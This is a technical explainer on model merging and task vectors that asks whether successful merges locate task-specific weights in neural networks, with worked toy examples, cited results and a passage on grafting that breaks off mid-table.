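# Model merging as a way to locate task-specific components in neural networks

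## Fine-tuned models, task vectors and merging

Model merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. For example, an engineer can take two copies of a language model, one with extra training in mathematics and the other in programming, and combine their corresponding weights to get a single network of the same size that may be able to do both. Merging is appealing mainly because it takes little or no further training. Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Model Merging*, argue that it is also useful for interpretability, the study of how networks produce their behaviour, because a good merging method has to separate the weights that matter for a task from those that don't.

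### Weights, activations and the parts of a transformer

A neural network's parameters, or weights, are numbers that training sets and that stay fixed while people use the network. The network also computes new numbers, called activations, for each input. Khan and colleagues point out that merging generally works on the weights, whereas interpretability research generally works on the activations.

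Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer computes an update from the vectors and adds it to them. The running total is called the residual stream, which *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes as the main pathway carrying the model's internal representation from layer to layer. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

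Attention heads and neurons are the two kinds of unit that add vectors to the stream. Each layer has many attention heads side by side, which move information between positions in the text, so that the vector for "it" can pick up something from a noun ten words earlier. Neurons make up the layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which handles each position separately. In the simplest design, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and neurons as its basic units because both add a vector to a shared total. "Component" is the general word for any unit of the network, whether a single weight, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, or a direction in a weight matrix (a fixed pattern across many weights at once).

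### The task vector

Fine-tuning starts from a base model, a network that has already learned from a large body of general data, and continues training on something narrower. The result is a fine-tuned model, or "expert" in the merging literature. It has the same architecture as the base, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other and one can subtract. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, named the difference the task vector:

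τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ is the full list of weights, so τ has one entry per parameter. Adding τ to the base model gives the fine-tuned model by definition, but subtracting it is more interesting. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on Wikipedia text (a measure of prediction error) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same magnitude changed neither figure, so the effect depended on the task vector's direction and not just its size.

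The simplest merge is a plain average of the experts' weights. Task arithmetic is slightly more general. It adds up the task vectors, scales the sum by a number α, and adds the result to the base:

θ_merged = θ_base + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

Researchers usually choose α by trying several values on held-out data. Setting α to 1/n gives the plain average again. A made-up network with three weights and two experts is enough to show the difference:

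| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |
| Expert A | 1.8 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Expert B | 1.0 | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| Task vector A | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| Task vector B | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| Plain average (α = 0.5) | 1.4 | 2.35 | −1.1 |
| Task arithmetic (α = 1) | 1.8 | 2.7 | −1.2 |

Only expert A changed the first weight. Averaging the two experts halves that change, while task arithmetic with α = 1 keeps all of it. The experts changed the third weight in opposite directions, and neither method reproduces either expert's value for it.

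Adding task vectors works surprisingly well in real networks. Ilharco and colleagues took eight image classifiers, all fine-tuned from the same CLIP model, and added their task vectors in pairs. The merged models kept 98.9% of the fine-tuned models' accuracy on average, and the best merge of all eight kept 91.2%. The team also found that task vectors for different tasks are nearly orthogonal (their cosine similarity is near zero) and speculated that this is why adding them does so little damage. Orthogonal task vectors can still change the same weights. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but each changes both weights.

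*MergeBench* (He, Zeng et al., 2025) built Llama and Gemma experts in five fields, including mathematics, coding and safety, and compared eight methods of merging them. On pretrained models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, the best methods recovered up to about 80% of the experts' performance. At 8 to 9 billion parameters, they consistently recovered over 90%.

### Interference, and two attempts to reduce it

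Merging loses performance mostly through interference, where adding one task's weight changes makes the network worse at another. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) traces interference to two sources, both present in the toy example. The first is redundancy. A weight that matters a good deal to one expert may have changed little, or to no purpose, in the others, so averaging shrinks its change (weight 1). The second is sign conflict, where experts change the same weight in opposite directions (weight 3). The paper found sign conflicts even between two models, and they became more frequent as more models were merged.

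TIES has three steps. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector and resets the rest to zero. Then, for each weight, it adds up the positive and negative changes separately across experts and chooses the sign with the larger total. Finally, it averages the remaining changes that have the chosen sign. Suppose TIES keeps the two largest changes of each expert in the table. The first step removes A's +0.1. On weight 3, B's −0.6 outweighs A's +0.4, so A's change is dropped too. The merged task vector is (+0.8, +0.6, −0.6) and, with α = 1, the merged weights are 1.8, 2.6 and −1.6. The merged model keeps all of B's changes but only the largest of A's.

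Yadav and colleagues based the trimming step on a test of eleven task-specific models, in which keeping only the largest 20% of the values in each task vector performed comparably to keeping all of them. The full method raised the average score of merged T5-large models (T5 is a language model from Google) to 76.9, from 73.3 with task arithmetic. The separate experts averaged 88.8, so most of the gap between them and the merged models remained.

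*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces DARE, an even cruder method that drops each change at random with probability p and multiplies the remaining changes by 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, about nine in ten changes become zero and the rest grow tenfold. Rescaling preserves the task vector's average effect on a neuron. The task vector shifts the neuron's weighted sum by Δh = Σ Δwⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ are the inputs and Δwⱼ the weight changes. Each term survives with probability 1 − p and is then multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so the average shift over many random draws is still Δh. Dropping changes also reduces interference between merged experts. If two experts each keep a random tenth of their changes, both keep their change to a given weight only about one time in a hundred.

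An average over draws is no guarantee for any one draw, though. The variance around Δh is p/(1 − p) times the sum of the squared terms, which stays harmless only while the individual changes are small. That fits what Yu and colleagues observed. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples mostly moved weights by less than 0.002, and there DARE could discard 90% of the changes, sometimes 99%, at little cost. Continued pretraining on large amounts of new text moved weights by around 0.03, and DARE stopped working. The rescaling is also essential, since dropping even 30 or 40% of the changes without it noticeably hurt the models. (That a random tenth of the changes can do the job of the whole is awkward for anyone hoping to say which weights hold a skill.)

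It is doubtful that TIES or DARE beats plain task arithmetic on current models. In MergeBench, TIES ranked in the middle of the field alongside task arithmetic, and DARE tended to rank lower. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged publicly available fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, twelve per base model, without choosing experts for complementary skills. They tested whether the merged model could beat the base and every individual expert. Only task arithmetic reliably produced such a model, with an average gain generally under 1%. TIES stayed very close to the base model, but this may be weak evidence against the method, because the team set its scaling factor to 0.1, which kept the merged weights close to the base.

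### Why merging normally needs a common base

All of this arithmetic assumes that weight number 5,000 has a similar role in every model, which is generally false for networks trained separately from random starting weights. If hidden neuron 1 in a network responds to digits and hidden neuron 2 to capital letters, swapping the two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network computing exactly the same function. But averaging the original network with the swapped copy turns each of these neurons into half digit detector, half capital detector. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) describes this symmetry in matrix form. If P is a matrix that reorders neurons, then replacing W₁ by PW₁, b₁ by Pb₁ and W₂ by W₂Pᵀ leaves every output unchanged, where W₁ and b₁ are the weights and offsets leading into the hidden layer and W₂ the weights leading out of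 it. A small network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10^3498 such orderings, and the one that training arrives at depends on the random seed.

Fine-tuning from a common base avoids the problem, since every expert starts with the same ordering of neurons and training changes it very little. The experts also tend to stay close to one another, as measured by the loss barrier. To find it, researchers compute the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) at points along the straight line between two models' weights and record how far it rises above the average of the losses at the two ends. If the barrier is near zero, the two models are in one connected low-loss region, or basin, and their average should work too.

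Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, ran this test on image networks. They found no barrier between two copies fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, but they did find one between two networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. A shared starting point is therefore not enough, and the pretraining itself contributes something. The fine-tuned copies also ended up closer together in weight space. On clip-art images they were 178 units apart, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, give a bound that shows why distance matters. The loss at the midpoint exceeds the average loss of the two ends by at most (L/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where L limits how sharply the loss surface can bend. For the same L, the larger distance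 allows a rise about twenty times as big. However, both networks in each of Neyshabur's pairs had learned the same task. Merging experts in different tasks requires more, and the evidence that it can be done is mainly that merged models such as the CLIP ones work.

The rule has exceptions in both directions. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) examined text classifiers fine-tuned from one BERT model (an early transformer from Google) on the same data, varying only the random seed. Some pairs had large barriers. The models fell into clusters, and on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, one cluster relied on overlapping words while the other was sensitive to syntax. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) reports that barriers between experts also grow with training time, though they stayed below 0.35 even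 at five times the reference length for experts trained with LoRA, a technique that confines each matrix's change to a few directions.

Networks with no common base can also be merged, but their neurons have to be matched first. Ainsworth and colleagues did this for two independently trained image networks and removed the barrier between them. In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li (2026) used a broader set of function-preserving transformations to reduce the barriers between separately trained language models to near zero. A common base is still very convenient because it makes this alignment step unnecessary.

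### What it means to locate a behaviour

*From Concepts to Components* (2025) defines localisation as mapping a model's behaviours to specific components. The standard example is the induction head, which helps a model predict "B" after "A" by copying from an earlier "A B" in the text. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes this mechanism as a composition of two heads. The same survey also reports an analysis of BERT in which single heads identified grammatical relations, such as the direct object of a verb, with over 75% accuracy.

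Other behaviours involve a sequence of steps in different parts of the network. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) summarises factual recall as three steps: early MLP layers add attributes to the representation of the subject, information about the relation moves to the last position in the text, and attention heads there extract the requested attribute. Individual neurons can also be the wrong unit to look for, because a network has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, and a concept is often spread over many of them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives this spreading, called superposition, as the reason MLP layers are hard to interpret.

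People want such maps partly out of scientific curiosity and partly for safety. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists greater assurance about how AI systems will behave among the main benefits the field could deliver. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that testers think to try, and a model can pass them for the wrong reasons. If engineers knew which components produced an unwanted behaviour, they could monitor those components or edit them without retraining everything else. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) share this hope but consider it unclear whether current methods can address the failures that behavioural testing misses.

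A task vector alone does not show which components are specific to a task. It has an entry for every weight in the network, and fine-tuning changes many weights that make no difference to behaviour on the task.

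## The argument that merging shows where a behaviour is stored

Khan and colleagues argue that merging methods can fill this gap, and the title of their survey calls merging the "sister" of interpretability. Suppose that two experts are language models trained on two different languages. A good merging method would have to tell the weights that encode one language from the weights that handle reasoning about meaning in both. If it can do that, it has also found out something about where each behaviour sits in the network. Written out in steps, the argument is:

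1. What a model learned in fine-tuning lies in the difference between its weights and the base model's weights.
2. To avoid interference, a merging method has to separate the weights that are specific to one task from the weights that several tasks share.
3. If the merged model works, the method separated them correctly.

Therefore a successful merging method maps components to behaviours. Khan and colleagues do not set out the argument this way, and they do not state step 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

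Khan and colleagues' main evidence is what they call mode directedness, the claim that particular directions in weight space within one low-loss basin correspond to particular behaviours. Task arithmetic is the clearest case, since adding a task vector adds a skill and subtracting it removes one. Khan and colleagues also conclude that a few main directions account for a task, because TIES and DARE can discard most of a task vector with little loss of performance. But a direction in weight space doesn't necessarily identify a location in the network. It has one entry per weight, so a meaningful "toxicity direction" could have nonzero entries in every layer.

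### Proposals for using merging this way

Khan and colleagues suggest three uses of merging for interpretability. The first is to align the neurons of several models that share a behaviour and look for the parameters they have in common. The second is to merge models trained on different random samples of the data, or with different training settings, to find the parameters that matter to the task regardless of those differences. The third draws on clusters in weight space, where language models fine-tuned on the same dataset lie close together and models fine-tuned for the same task on different datasets form looser groups.

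Their worked example is toxicity. They would apply a merging method such as ZipIt! or OTFusion to several models and look for sets of parameters responsible for toxic output. ZipIt! pairs neurons whose activations are highly correlated and merges only those. OTFusion can match a neuron in one model to a weighted mixture of neurons in another. Either method would produce a list of matched neurons, and they hope that common patterns among these would show how toxicity arises.

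Khan and colleagues propose these experiments without running them, and it is not obvious that they would work. Toxic models also share abilities such as English grammar, so matching their neurons would mostly find general-purpose components unless someone compared them with harmless models too. Merging across data and settings is more promising because it guards against findings that depend on one training run, but a weight could change in the same way in every run and still do nothing for the task. Clusters seem the least useful because a model's position in weight space depends on all its weights, so it might reveal that a model is toxic but not which part makes it so. ZipIt! finds its matches by comparing activations, even though Khan and colleagues recommend merging partly because they find activation-based methods brittle.

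### What the weight difference contains

In one sense, step 1 is true by definition, because of how the task vector is computed. But the argument works only if the changed weights are the ones that carry out the behaviour. If the base model could already do the task and fine-tuning only made it do so more often, the task vector would identify the weights that trigger the behaviour, and the weights that carry it out might not have changed.

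There is some reason to expect this. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, interprets task vectors as approximate gradients. After a single epoch of gradient descent, the task vector is the negative gradient of the task loss at the base weights, multiplied by the learning rate η:

τ = −η ∇L(θ₀)

Each entry of the gradient measures how much the loss would change if one weight moved slightly. The entry is large where changing the weight would improve performance and small where it would not, including in components that already work well. So a task vector could be close to zero in the parts of the network that matter most to the task.

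Reinforcement learning for mathematics looks like a clear case of teaching a new skill. The model writes solutions, and training makes the ones that reach the right answer more likely. Yet Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got the same improvement without changing any weights. They forced the base model Olmo-3-7B to begin each response with two tokens: a full stop with a blank line after it, and then the word "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. They also let one model write the opening and the other continue:

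| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Trained | 43.7% |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1% |
| Trained | Base | 77.7% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the opening. Using the trained weights after a bad opening hardly helps, and the base weights do fine if the opening is good.

The task vector is consistent with this. Wang and colleagues split the change in each matrix into directions, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and adds one vector to the residual stream. In the last MLP layer, two directions made up 56% of the update (measured by squared size), and both aligned with "Okay", paragraph breaks and related tokens. Someone who searched this task vector for the weights behind mathematical reasoning would therefore largely find weights that make the model output "Okay".

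The reasoning itself seems to come from an earlier stage of training, in which 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples opened with "Okay". When the team repeated that stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout the data, accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. No opening they tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much, though, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already wrote out its solutions, gained only 2 or 3 points.

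Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reached a similar conclusion by making the change itself very small. They used reinforcement learning to train just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, probably too few to contain much mathematics. This raised the score of a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Part of that gain may come from prompts and answer formats, since the paper also lists another team's evaluation in which the untrained model scored 88.2%. But the model's average over six mathematics benchmarks also rose, from 40.3 to 50.1, and training all 7.6 billion parameters only raised it to 55.2.

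A small change in this sense is not a local one. The method updates a weight matrix W as

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₖPₖ)Vᵀ

where U, Σ and V come from W itself, the P's are fixed random matrices, and training adjusts only the v's. Many matrices across the network share the same v's. Thirteen numbers therefore change weights all over the model, and a list of changed weights would be enormous.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written solutions, reached only 83% with 13 parameters. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. So the weight difference may hold more of the behaviour when training supplies new content than when it rewards something the model can already do.

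The toxicity example has the same problem. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, first located toxicity in GPT-2 medium. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from the residual stream, then looked for neurons whose output vectors pointed in a similar direction to the classifier's weight vector. Many of these output vectors promoted swear words and insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's residual stream lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

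Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely than the other. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the toxic neurons' weights barely changed. Instead, small adjustments across many layers shifted the residual stream so that those neurons fired less, and the team could restore the toxic behaviour by reactivating them. Comparing the weights before and after DPO would therefore not single out these neurons.

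Training a model to be toxic may leave clearer traces than training it not to be. A later study of four models, *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), also describes the explanation based on a few toxic neurons as incomplete, so the behaviour may never have been confined to a small part of the network.

Weight changes can also outlast their effects on behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026), researchers wrote a behavioural change directly into a model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. Fine-tuning undid much of the change in behaviour but left the edit itself almost intact. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), later training made some models lose their reasoning, and twenty further updates on the base model's responses to general chat prompts closed 97 to 98% of the resulting gap. In both cases, the behaviour depended on whether the rest of the network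 still used something already present.

*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026), by contrast, concluded that reasoning training reorganises the dynamics of a network's activations globally. It modelled activations in networks with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters as transitions between a small number of hidden states. Its conclusion may still be compatible with Wang's result, because a model that starts a solution differently goes on to write different text, which produces different activations. When Wang and colleagues gave the base and trained models identical preceding text, the two made similar predictions after the first couple of tokens.

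### Separate effects without separate weights

Merging does require that one task's changes leave the other tasks alone. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, call this weight disentanglement and define it formally. Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for input x with weights θ, and suppose that no input belongs to more than one task. The network is disentangled if, for the scaling factors αₜ in use,

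f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ) when x belongs to task t

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀) when x belongs to none of the tasks

By this definition, each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. The definition does not specify which weights the task vectors change. A network whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ shows why that matters. Task A is to output 2 for the input (1, 1), task B is to output 2 for (1, −1), and the network receives no other inputs.

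| | Weights (w₁, w₂) | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Expert A | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Expert B | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Merged model (α = 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |

The merge is perfect, even though both experts changed both weights. In the merged model, w₂ is back at its base value. Anyone using that model to locate the tasks would therefore attribute both to w₁ alone, which is correct for the merged model but not for the experts.

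The same thing can happen in larger networks. For small changes, adding τ_B shifts the output on an input x by approximately τ_B · ∇f(x; θ₀), a sum of one product per weight. The sum is zero when the tasks use separate weights, because every product is zero, but also when positive and negative products cancel. Here τ_B is (1, −1) and the gradient on task A's input is (1, 1), so the sum is 1 − 1 = 0.

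Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured disentanglement by counting how often a merge of two tasks gives a different prediction from the relevant task vector alone. In CLIP, disagreements were rare close to the base weights and more common once the scaling factors exceeded 1. The property comes from pretraining. When the team fine-tuned randomly initialised networks on eight image tasks, the individual networks averaged 48.5% accuracy, but the merged network scored only 5.5%, about the same as with no training. They also stress that disentanglement doesn't guarantee good performance, because a task vector can affect only its own task's inputs and still give wrong answers on them.

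In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied the case in which behaviours would be easiest to locate, where each task relies on its own, non-overlapping set of internal features. They proved that this separation is enough for disentanglement, under the same small-change approximation. But they also say that real networks rarely separate tasks this way, because different tasks tend to use the same features.

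Their remedy leaves the overlap in place. During fine-tuning, they add a penalty that pushes the columns of each weight update towards orthogonality, which also makes the task vectors of different tasks more nearly orthogonal. On the largest CLIP model they tested, this raised the merged model's average accuracy over eight tasks from 84.1% to 88.2%. As a share of the individual experts' accuracy, it rose from 89% to 100%, partly because the experts got worse. The figures imply that their accuracy fell from roughly 94% to 88%. Still, the penalty improved merging without requiring anyone to assign particular weights to particular tasks.

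Plain task arithmetic adds whole task vectors together without deciding which weights belong to which task, and it still worked well for the eight CLIP experts. Merging therefore requires the task vectors to have roughly separate effects, but they can change the same weights.

### What a successful merge is evidence of

If good merges came from correctly separating the tasks' weights, methods that work harder at separation should do better. The merges of public language models by Hitit and colleagues are a large test of this, with six methods and sixteen standard benchmarks. The table gives the average result of merging all twelve checkpoints of a base model, for five of the methods:

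| Method | What it does with the experts' changes | Accuracy relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | Adds them | +1.02 |
| TIES | Drops small changes and sign conflicts | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | Averages them and pulls the result towards the base | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | Keeps each expert's strongest directions and makes them orthogonal | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | Adds them, then makes all directions equally strong | −5.36 |

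The sixth method, Subspace Boosting, is an add-on that strengthens the weaker directions of a merge. Combined with task arithmetic, it gained 1.07 with twelve models but lost 4.52 with two. Plain task arithmetic's average gain rose steadily with the number of models, and with six or more it was the only method to beat the base in every combination tested. It never beat the best single checkpoint of Llama 3.1 8B, which was unusually strong. TSV-Merge, which does the most to keep experts separate, got worse with more experts.

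Separation may still be useful despite this result. The checkpoints had overlapping and sometimes conflicting purposes, and fewer than half of them beat their own base model. The benchmarks measured general ability, not whether each expert's particular skill survived the merge. On the more clearly divided tasks that Yadav and colleagues used, TIES outperformed task arithmetic. TSV-Merge and Iso-C also moved the weights several times further from the base than the other methods did, and Hitit and colleagues suspect that this distance caused their losses. But if a merge can fail because it moved the weights too far, its failure is weak evidence about whether it assigned weights to the right tasks, and its success may owe more to a well-chosen scale than to correct assignment.

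Perhaps one could look inside the merged model and find out where the tasks collide. Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, tried a direct version of this on Qwen2.5 models. The method runs the same prompt through the base model, the base with task A's changes, the base with task B's changes, and the base with both. At each layer, it then computes

I = h_AB − h_A − h_B + h_base

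where h is the activation vector in each run. If the two tasks' effects simply add up, I is zero. Anything left over is interaction between them.

Zhu subtracted the interaction term, I, from the activations of merges that had collapsed, and none of them recovered. The damage came from the shifts that each task's changes produce on their own. These shifts can still interfere with other tasks, since B's shift may spoil the answers to A's questions, but the interaction term doesn't measure this. Among the collapsed merges, the method that preserved behaviour best had the highest measured interaction. A researcher who used this measurement to find the harmful components would have picked the wrong ones.

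The success of a merge also depends on things other than the expert under study. *Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) examines 28 measures of how two models relate, and how the measures that predict a good merge change with the merging method and the partner. It also cites findings that training an expert for too long makes it merge worse. A model could therefore keep a behaviour, or get better at it, while becoming harder to merge. DARE can also keep a different random tenth of a task vector each time and succeed each time. Step 3 would imply that each of those random selections is the correct location.

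### Five tests for a located component

Part of the trouble is that "this is where the behaviour is stored" can mean several things, which call for different experiments:

| A component is… | if… | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | transplanting it into the base model is enough to produce the behaviour | Copy its fine-tuned weights into the base |
| Necessary | the fine-tuned model loses the behaviour without it | Reset its weights to their base values |
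| Specific | it affects this behaviour and leaves others nearly unchanged | Measure other behaviours after the transplant and the reset |
| Unique | no other component of similar size would do the same job | Look for alternatives and test them |
| Stable | the same component turns up when the seed, data, optimiser or locating method changes | Repeat the training and the search |

Weight disentanglement resembles specificity, but it applies to a whole task vector. A task vector can affect only its own task even if many of its weights individually affect several tasks.

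Sufficiency and necessity are easy to confuse, so it helps to write them with a mask m, which has a one for every weight in the component and a zero for every other weight. Multiplying entry by entry (⊙) keeps only the component's part of the task vector. The two experiments then produce these networks:

transplant: θ₀ + m ⊙ τ

reset: θ_fine-tuned − m ⊙ τ = θ₀ + (1 − m) ⊙ τ

The right-hand side of the second line is the base model with every change except the component's, so resetting a component gives the same network as transplanting everything else. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, a component is therefore necessary exactly when the rest of the task vector is not sufficient. Resetting a component and transplanting it alone test different networks, and neither result predicts the other.

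Researchers can express both results as a share of the difference that fine-tuning made. If B(θ) measures the behaviour of a network with weights θ, then

transplant score = [B(θ₀ + m ⊙ τ) − B(θ₀)] / [B(θ_fine-tuned) − B(θ₀)]

reset score = [B(θ_fine-tuned) − B(θ_fine-tuned − m ⊙ τ)] / [B(θ_fine-tuned) − B(θ₀)]

A transplant score of 1 means that transplanting the component transfers the whole behaviour, and a reset score of 1 means that resetting the component eliminates the behaviour.

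### Two toy networks

Two networks with only two weights, a and b, are enough to drive the scores to opposite extremes. In both, a = b = 0 in the base model and a = b = 1 after fine-tuning. One network outputs (a + b)x and the other outputs abx. The behaviour counts as present (B = 1) if the output is above 0.5 when x = 1, and as absent (B = 0) otherwise. Testing weight a gives:

| | Sum network, (a + b)x | Product network, abx |
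|---|---|---|
| Output of the base model (a = 0, b = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Output of the fine-tuned model (a = 1, b = 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Output after transplanting a into the base (a = 1, b = 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Output after resetting a in the fine-tuned model (a = 0, b = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Transplant score of a | 1 | 0 |
| Reset score of a | 0 | 1 |

Weight b gives the same results by symmetry. In the sum network, each weight is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary, because the other weight can produce it alone. In the product network, each weight is necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who only transplants weights would conclude that each weight stores the whole behaviour in the sum network and that neither does in the product network. A researcher who only resets weights would conclude the opposite about both networks.

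Real networks plausibly contain both arrangements. Two heads that promote the same answer independently resemble the sum. The induction mechanism, in which one head depends on the output of another, is closer to the product. (Nobody could train this particular product network by gradient descent from a = b = 0, since changing either weight alone has no effect there. It illustrates the logic and not the training.)

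The scores depend on the threshold as well as the wiring. If the threshold were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the sum network would get the same scores as the product network, because an output of 1 would no longer count. If the raw output were the measure, with no threshold, *a* would score one half on both tests. Benchmarks often apply a threshold by marking each answer right or wrong, so a component's apparent importance can depend on how researchers score the task.

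The same networks show what the other three tests add. Suppose the sum network has a second output, ax, which should stay at 0. Then only b is specific, although a and b score the same on the original behaviour. Neither weight is unique, because the other has the same effect. In the product network, the pair is the only sufficient set.

Stability can fail even when two networks compute the same function. A second training run of the sum network might end at a = 2 and b = 0, which gives the same output for every x. In that run, a is both sufficient and necessary, and b does nothing. A third run might end at a = 0 and b = 2, which reverses the roles. Thorough tests of a weight in only one of these runs could give a clear answer that does not hold in the next, so it is important to compare runs with different seeds.

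Merging adds a complication because it tests a component alongside another task's changes. Suppose that in the product network, expert B, trained for an unrelated task, also happens to set b = 1 but leaves a at 0. A merging method could then take a from expert A and b from expert B. The merged model would perform task A perfectly with only expert A's change to a. The behaviour would therefore seem to be stored in a, even though transplanting a alone into the base model would give an output of 0.

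## Transplanting a small set of fine-tuned weights

Transplanting weights into the base model avoids this complication, because no second expert can supply a missing piece. Choosing the weights is hard because a network with 100 million weights has 2^100,000,000 possible masks, too many to try. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) train the mask instead. They call the transplant "grafting" and the chosen weights a "region".

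### How grafting works

A grafted model is the transplant defined earlier, θ₀ + m ⊙ τ, written to show which model each weight comes from:

θ_graft = m ⊙ θ_fine-tuned + (1 − m) ⊙ θ₀

The goal is a mask with very few ones whose grafted model still has a low loss on the task.

Gradient descent can't flip a zero to a one, because it needs quantities that vary continuously. Panigrahi and colleagues therefore give each weight a score s and pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The search starts from a mask m₀ containing only the weights that moved most during fine-tuning, and the scores control how far the final mask departs from it:

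m = m₀ ⊙ (1 − σ(s)) + (1 − m₀) ⊙ σ(s)

At the start every σ(s) is close to 0, so m is almost the same as m₀. Raising a weight's score removes the weight from the region if it was in m₀ and adds it if it was not. The search takes only 100 gradient steps, which keeps the mask close to m₀ and therefore small. It trains only the scores and leaves the weights of both models fixed.

The chain rule shows which weights the search prefers. For a weight outside m₀, the gradient of the loss with respect to its score is

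∂L/∂s = g · τ · σ(s)(1 − σ(s))

where g is the gradient of the loss at that weight and τ is how much fine-tuning changed it. The score rises if gτ is negative, which means that moving the weight towards its fine-tuned value would reduce the loss. Expert A in the first toy network changed its weights by +0.8, +0.1 and +0.4. Suppose m₀ contains only weight 1, and the gradients at weights 2 and 3 are −5 and −0.5. The products are −0.5 and −0.2, so the score of weight 2 rises faster although weight 3 moved four times as far.

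The search uses labelled examples of the task, so it is a kind of training and could in principle assemble a solution that the fine-tuned model doesn't use. One check is whether the grafted and fine-tuned models make the same mistakes. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative, each was right about 92% of the time and they agreed on 95% of the sentences. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 86%. Some sentences are probably hard for any model, which would also raise agreement, but the result is at least consistent with the graft using part of the fine-tuned model's solution.

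### How much a tiny region recovers

Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, on 13 tasks such as sentiment analysis, topic classification and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Each region they transplanted contained at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

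In the main runs, with 4,096 training examples per class, average scores fell only from 92.0 to 91.3 on single-sentence tasks and from 84.3 to 80.9 on two-sentence tasks. Every graft kept over 95% of the fine-tuned score. With 64 examples per class, a few grafts kept slightly less than 95%.

The 95% figure is somewhat flattering, because the base model already gets many answers right. The transplant score, which counts only the gain from fine-tuning, is a stricter measure. Grafts of randomly chosen weights change almost nothing, so their accuracy can stand in for the base model's:

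| Task | Fine-tuned | Learned mask | Sensitive weights | Random weights | Transplant score of learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 1.01 |
| AG News (topic) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 0.94 |
| QNLI (does this text answer the question?) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 0.91 |
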